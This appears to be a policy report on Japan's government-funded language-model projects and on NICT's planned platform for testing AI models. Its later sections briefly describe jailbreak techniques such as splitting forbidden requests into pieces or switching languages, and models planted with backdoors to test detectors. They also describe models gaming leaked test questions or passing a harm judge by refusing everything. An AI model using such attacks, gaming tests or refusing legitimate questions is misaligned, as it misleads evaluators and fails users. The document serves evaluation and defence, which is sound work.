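Neither measure covers whether the data made any model better, and this is the largest gap. To find out, a developer could train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one with NICT's Japanese text and one with Japanese text from Common Crawl, and test both on Japanese law, customs and history. MIC's review contains no such comparison, and NICT's summary of the 208-billion-parameter model gives no test scores. NICT has trained many prototypes to compare ways of preparing data, so it may already have some of the answer.

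### LLM-jp's open alternative

The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a research institute under the education and science ministry, takes a different approach in its LLM-jp project, which publishes its models, training corpus and methods and is open to anyone who shares its aims. According to *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告* (Kurohashi 2026), a progress report by NII's director, more than 2,800 people had joined by July 2026. People had downloaded the project's models and datasets about 4.7 million times. Downloading takes little effort and many of the downloads were probably never used, so this number isn't comparable with NICT's five users, but it does suggest much wider access.

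The National Institute of Informatics (NII) built a corpus of 19.5 trillion tokens and used about 11.7 trillion of them to train its LLM-jp-4 models from scratch. The larger of the first two models scored 7.82 on a Japanese conversation test, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to NII's summary of the training project. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it was a weak comparison by 2026. In September 2026 NII released an improved series, LLM-jp-4.1, under a licence that allows commercial use, and also published the data for the final stages of training, according to its *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026).

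NII also tested its models' knowledge of Japanese culture, which the government says it cares about. On multiple-choice questions about topics such as how to behave in a hot spring, the two LLM-jp-4 models got 47% and 55% right, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 34% and Qwen3-8B got 21%. This is some of the best evidence that domestic training helps with Japanese culture, but NII wrote the questions and compared its models only with small foreign ones. Some models probably lost marks for the format of their answers as well as for choosing the wrong option. One older LLM-jp model scored 0.5%, although guessing would give about 25% if all the questions have four options, as the published example does.

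The project also weakens the copyright argument for keeping NICT's data closed, because NII has published a very large corpus, though much of it may already have been in public circulation. NII plans to develop opt-outs and incentives for authors, which could eventually make it easier to share more Japanese text.

### METI's support for model builders

METI's GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, helps companies pay for computing power and supports data collection and the sharing of know-how. PFN built a model with 100 billion parameters in the first round. In the second, it aimed to match that model's performance with 8 billion parameters and less than a tenth of the running cost, according to GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025). The smaller model scored 7.0 on the Japanese conversation test, against 6.4 for the larger one, in results published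 by NEDO, the agency that administers the funding. The public can therefore see what changed between the two models, but MIC's data programme offers no such comparison.

METI's newest project is far bigger. On 30 June 2026 the ministry announced that Noetra, a company, would lead the project and that it would receive METI's 387.3 billion yen for robot models, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each took more than 10% of Noetra, according to Nation Thailand's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. Noetra and a research institute under METI plan to release a first model as early as fiscal 2026 and an improved one every year of the five-year project.

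### Is it wise to run these efforts in parallel?

There is a decent case for supporting several projects. Noetra needs data from factories and machines, which NICT's web archive cannot provide. NII's openness lets researchers study how models work, and more than half of its centre's members are students, many of whom later take jobs in industry. NICT can supply text that nobody could easily publish. METI's funding for computers and MIC's data also complement each other. PFN developed earlier PLaMo models with GENIAC's support, then used NICT's text for the next generation. The government also has other projects to fall back on if one fails.

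The main argument against funding both efforts is that skilled people and computers are scarce. PFN works with NICT, has received GENIAC support and is sending engineers to Noetra. NICT and NII both trained their models on the public supercomputer ABCI. Some of the models are also very similar. PFN and NICT made general-purpose models with 8 billion and 31 billion parameters, while NII's latest series includes models with about 8.6 billion and 33 billion. Both groups trained from scratch, mainly in Japanese and English, within about a year of each other. Foreign developers have much larger budgets, so Japan can hardly afford to pay twice for nearly the same model.

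The separate projects for robots, open research and restricted data seem worth keeping, but the overlap in mid-sized text models is hard to defend unless the groups learn from each other's results. NICT and NII could start by measuring what NICT's archive adds to a model, which MIC's targets leave out. They could retrain a small LLM-jp model with NICT's text in place of the usual Japanese web data and keep everything else the same. NII already lists NICT among its partners, and NII's training recipe is public.

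## Building a public system to test AI models

NICT's training data can help a company build a model, but someone also has to check the finished models so that a city office choosing between PLaMo and a foreign rival can decide which one to trust.

By November 2025, MIC had concluded that it would have to determine which models were "reliable" under Japanese standards and urge companies and public bodies to prefer them, according to The Star's *Japan plans to build an AI system to asses the credibility* (2025), which reprinted a Yomiuri Shimbun report. Many Japanese companies outside the project said in hearings that they valued third-party evaluation, according to Torisawa's (2026) presentation on the active evaluation platform, *NICTの能動的評価基盤について*.

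### Why a fixed list of questions is not enough

In most safety tests today, the tester gives a model a prepared list of questions and checks the answers. A model trained on that list can score well without being any safer. NICT, PFN and Sakura Internet pointed out this weakness on 14 October 2026, when they announced their plan to put the platform into use, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

If a public test includes a request to write a fake email from a bank, a developer could add that request and a refusal to the model's training data. The model would then pass the test but might still write a fake letter from the tax office.

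Fixed lists also go out of date. The three partners pointed out that people keep finding new uses for AI and new ways to misuse it, and that foreign models are spreading in Japan without enough safety testing there. They cited a preliminary report by the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, which found that safety measures were not keeping up with the technology.

### From a risky question to a correction

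The platform is meant to generate its own test questions and keep replacing them. NICT calls these *kiwadoi* (roughly "borderline" or "risky") prompts. WISDOM-AR, one of two components that already work as prototypes, generates them in large numbers. In a published example, it generated a prompt asking for a deceptive email in the name of an invented but authoritative-sounding organisation.

The system then gives the question to the model under test and collects the answer. In this case, a publicly available model wrote a message that could have been used in an investment scam. WISDOM-AR rated the answer harmful, with the explanation that it could lead to financial loss.

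In the last step, the platform is supposed to turn the fault into training data. For the scam email, this could be the same request paired with a refusal and a short warning about fraud. The developer would train the model further on many such pairs, and the platform would test it again with new questions. This only works if the developer cooperates, since NICT cannot retrain a foreign company's closed model. The Star reported that MIC was considering having NICT supply such data to Japanese firms to help them fix the faults the tests revealed.

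Writing the questions is probably the hardest part, because a generator that only varies known attacks will miss new risks, just as a fixed list does. NICT hopes to find new risks by combining AI systems that work on different principles and give each other hints.

The evidence that this helps is thin so far. In one demonstration, NICT asked an early version of its 208-billion-parameter model about the risks of foreign LLMs and how to deal with them automatically. The model proposed a cycle of evaluating, correcting and retraining, much like NICT's own plan. But Torisawa explained that the prompt had supplied the main ideas, including search-based question answering, self-improving LLMs and a US military theory of decision-making. In another demonstration, a combined system produced a scenario in which AI with emotions attacks people to preserve itself and society collapses, which is a very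 old idea in science fiction. A better test would give the system only material from before a certain date and check whether it came up with attacks that people discovered later.

### Checking answers against the web

The second prototype, WISDOM-CE, looks for factual errors and bias by comparing a model's answer with a large number of web pages. In the published example, a foreign LLM wrote a passage about Momotaro, a folk tale in which a boy born from a peach sails to Onigashima, the island of the ogres, with a dog, a monkey and a pheasant. The passage contradicted the dog's role as a companion, and WISDOM-CE found the error because the version on web pages was different.

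NICT built both prototypes on WISDOM X, which has been on public trial since 2015. According to Otake (2024) in *NICTにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発*, NICT released a deep-learning version in March 2021, and the system draws on 16 billion pages. WISDOM X lists short answers to "what", "why", "how" and "what happens if" questions, whereas an ordinary search engine returns pages for the user to read. For example, a user can ask which gene gives rise to language ability, see FOXP2 among the answers, and then ask how FOXP2 does so.

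In a January 2025 research plan, MIC described how NICT could use this to check text written by an LLM. The planned system appears to be a forerunner of WISDOM-CE, although the two may differ in detail. The planned system would split the text into clauses and turn each clause into at least 16 questions on average. For a text about Momotaro, one question might be "Who went to Onigashima with Momotaro?" The system would then search web pages and government documents for answers, identify which answers support or contradict the clause, and write comments on what to correct.

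Checking an LLM's finished text can catch some of the errors the model introduces while writing, which can happen even with the common method of letting it search first. The check needs only the text, so it works on any company's model.

Nearly everything published about the platform comes from the people building or funding it, so most of the objections in the rest of this section are inferences from its design. The few that come from a named source are marked.

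Momotaro is an easy case for this method because the standard version of a folk tale is roughly the one most people tell, so agreeing with the web is nearly the same as being correct. With a popular medical myth, a correct answer could contradict thousands of pages. Web pages also increasingly contain text written by LLMs, so a mistake that models often make could end up looking like common knowledge. Folk tales also have regional versions, and a checker that marked those as errors would work against the programme's aim of protecting Japanese culture.

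The system could also misjudge rare facts. MIC's plan treats a lack of answers as a sign that a claim is unreliable. This is reasonable for a claim about the prime minister, whom thousands of pages discuss. But if a model correctly describes a village festival that no website mentions, the system would count the lack of answers as evidence against the description.

NICT has partial answers to these objections. It presents WISDOM-CE's findings as possible errors, which allows a person to check them. Government documents can also correct information from the web on matters such as tax rules or evacuation procedures. So WISDOM-CE seems useful for finding passages worth checking, but a count of contradictions would be a poor measure of how truthful a model is.

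### How often the automatic judge is wrong

The partners say only that the components are becoming able to detect hate speech, defamation, plausible-sounding errors and biased output. Neither Torisawa's presentation nor Nihon Jiji Shimbun's detailed account of the October announcement gives an error rate for either prototype.

MIC's 2025 plan sets targets for a text-checking tool, which are the nearest published figures to a measurement of how well the platform judges models. For 90% of questions that have an answer, at least one of the tool's top three answers should be suitable. The tool should also write valid comments on 80% of the clauses it checks, which would still leave an average of one clause in five without a valid comment.

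Error rates matter because serious faults may be rare. If a model gave 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the judge caught 90 of those but also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag 585 answers, 495 of them harmless. A developer could handle this by having staff read the flagged answers. But if MIC urged public bodies to avoid models that did badly, a ranking based on the raw number of flagged answers could be quite unfair.

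NICT could measure this without much difficulty. Several people could grade a sample of answers without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts, and NICT could then publish how often those verdicts matched theirs for each kind of fault. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, since any faults it missed would be in those.

Another weakness of a judge that checks only for harm is that a model can pass by refusing everything. PFN says PLaMo 3.0 Prime refused to answer a question about improper conduct, while its latest model, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, explains the question's mistaken premise. The platform would have to reward such explanations, which are harder to judge automatically than refusals.

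### Who decides what is balanced

Torisawa says the platform should judge balance, as well as discrimination, encouragement of crime and false information. He doesn't define balance in the presentation. A balanced answer on whether Japan should restart more nuclear reactors, for example, would presumably give the main arguments for and against.

The Senkaku Islands are a harder case because Japan's government maintains that there is no territorial dispute over them. An answer that gave equal weight to the Japanese and Chinese claims could be judged balanced or faulty, depending on who wrote the criterion. NICT's design also relies on trusted data that includes public documents. These are reliable for practical matters such as renewing a passport, but on political questions they present only one side's view.

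MIC funds the platform, sets NICT's goals and wants to steer public bodies towards models that meet Japanese standards. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to build models that give answers that the judge rates highly, even if MIC does not intend to use the platform to enforce official opinions. MIC could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for political topics along with sample answers, and by letting people outside the government help write them.

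### The plan for fiscal 2027

The three partners had already agreed in September 2025 to work towards a commercial version of NICT's evaluation platform. Sakura has since run the components on its own computers to study their requirements. The table shows what each partner plans to do next and how it is connected to the models the platform might test.

| Partner | Next task | Connection with the models |
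|---|---|---|
| NICT | Improve the platform and supply the technology to Sakura | Developed the base of recent PLaMo models with PFN |
| PFN | Develop a new PLaMo model and build it into the platform | Sells PLaMo |
| Sakura | Try the platform on Japanese and foreign models and check whether its verdicts are valid | Sells access to PLaMo and other models |

Sakura aims to start running the platform in fiscal 2027. The partners have not announced which models they will test, how often they will test them, or how much of the results they will publish. How much they publish matters most to the city office, because results that only Sakura and the developers see may help improve the models but won't help anyone else choose between them.

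NICT also still has to combine the two prototypes with other components, and it needs more computers. In March 2026, before a tender, it invited suppliers to send information and comments on equipment for the platform by 27 April. It wants separate systems for training and running AI models, and at least 100 pebibytes of usable storage, according to the official procurement notice, *政府調達令和8年3月18日* (2026). That is about 2,500 times its 44.3 TB training set, so NICT presumably plans to store much else besides cleaned text, such as raw web pages, search indexes and copies of models.

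MIC's targets for fiscal 2026 are much smaller. The platform should support one evaluation criterion and complete one evaluation, so NICT could meet both targets by testing a single model for hate speech. MIC had no results to report in its August 2026 evaluation. Low targets are sensible in the first year of a research project, but these fall short of the platform MIC describes, which has many criteria and can cope with unforeseen risks. The targets also measure only whether an evaluation took place, so NICT would meet them even if the verdicts were wrong.

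### Sharing the work with Japan AISI

NICT is meant to build an automatic system that could apply Japan AISI's methods and criteria. In its *総務省重点施策2027*, MIC again lists cooperation with Japan AISI, as well as with METI's project to develop foundation models. The ministry was also considering having Japan AISI use the platform. MIC doesn't specify in either paper who would have final authority over the criteria.

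In practice the two bodies' work overlaps, because Japan AISI also develops testing tools. In October 2025 it set up a task force of Japanese and foreign companies, including SB Intuitions and NTT, to improve AISI's evaluation environment and find ways to use it, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026). The task force wants tests that avoid both unsafe AI and AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it.

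Japan AISI has also taken on JAI-Trust, a project in which AI developers and researchers write shared safety tests for generative AI in Japan. About 60 people attended its first meeting in autumn 2025. NII's LLM centre paid for most of the first year, and the project moved under Japan AISI in fiscal 2026, according to *JAI-Trust* (Sekine, 2026).

JAI-Trust deals with the problem of leaked questions mainly through secrecy. In May 2026 it explained that the group planning its testing platform wants to hide the questions and grading criteria from the people who submit models, and to withhold verdicts on individual answers. The group recognises that this makes the tests less transparent. Unlike NICT's changing questions, however, secret questions let testers give every model the same test. If NICT's platform gives one model a better score in June than another got in March, the June questions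 may have been easier.

The two methods would work well together. JAI-Trust could use NICT's generator to find new risks to cover, and JAI-Trust's hidden questions could show whether NICT's scores hold up on a test that NICT didn't write. The groups at least know of each other's work, since Japan AISI has published both Torisawa's presentation and JAI-Trust's, dated 21 May 2026.

### NICT's other test system

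NICT has a separate project on AI security at CREATE, a centre it founded in February 2025. The CREATE team focuses on deliberate attacks that get round a model's safeguards, while WISDOM-AR tests for harmful answers in general. Takahashi's *AIセキュリティの評価基盤構築に向けて* describes a prototype that extends Purple Llama, a set of open security tools from Meta, so that testers can also run models on their own computers. The project covers commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and open ones such as Llama and DeepSeek.

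The team's safety questions use 14 kinds of attack. For example, an attacker might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join, or switch to another language. Most of the material comes from open collections, but Takahashi found almost no public Japanese data on such attacks. He suggests translating foreign examples, generating new ones with AI, or running a model and collecting the attacks that users try. WISDOM-AR could help because it can write questions in Japanese.

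The CREATE team is also preparing models with backdoors, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Because the testers know what they planted, they can check whether their system finds it. The active evaluation platform could use the same method to measure how many faults it misses. NICT showed the security system at the Interop Tokyo trade fair in June 2026, according to Cloud Watch's *NICT、タチコマが育つ「WarpDrive」新機能やLLMの「AIセキュリティ評価基盤」などを展示* (2026).

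### Can NICT test PLaMo fairly?

NICT helped develop the base models for PLaMo 3.0 and 3.1 Prime and supported PFN's safety evaluation of 3.1 Prime. It also does safety research with SB Intuitions, another likely candidate for testing. Sekine argues that it is difficult, or even insincere, for an organisation to evaluate its own model, and that standards set by a single organisation are not enough. He was explaining why Japan needs shared tests and did not mention NICT, but his argument applies quite directly to PLaMo.

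NICT's closeness to developers lets it find faults before a model goes on sale, and it knows the training data well enough to suggest why they occur. That makes it a good partner for internal testing. But the same closeness would give the companies that told NICT they valued third-party evaluation reason to doubt its rating of PLaMo.

The design makes the conflict worse in two ways. PFN plans to build its next PLaMo model into the platform, so a PLaMo model could help test other PLaMo models, and it may well miss the errors it shares with them. The correction data could also bring back the problem that the platform was meant to solve. A developer that trains on NICT's corrections teaches its model to give answers that NICT's judge rates highly, so the model will tend to score better with the same judge even on new questions. Some of that improvement would be real, but the platform's own scores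 couldn't show how much.

Neither Torisawa's presentation nor the published account of the October plan addresses this concern. The closest thing to a reply is Sakura's promise to check whether the evaluations are valid and look for ways to keep them valid. Sakura is a separate company, which helps a little, but it also sells PLaMo. Japan AISI would be a better choice to test models that NICT helped build, using a judge without PLaMo in it and questions that NICT and PFN have not seen.
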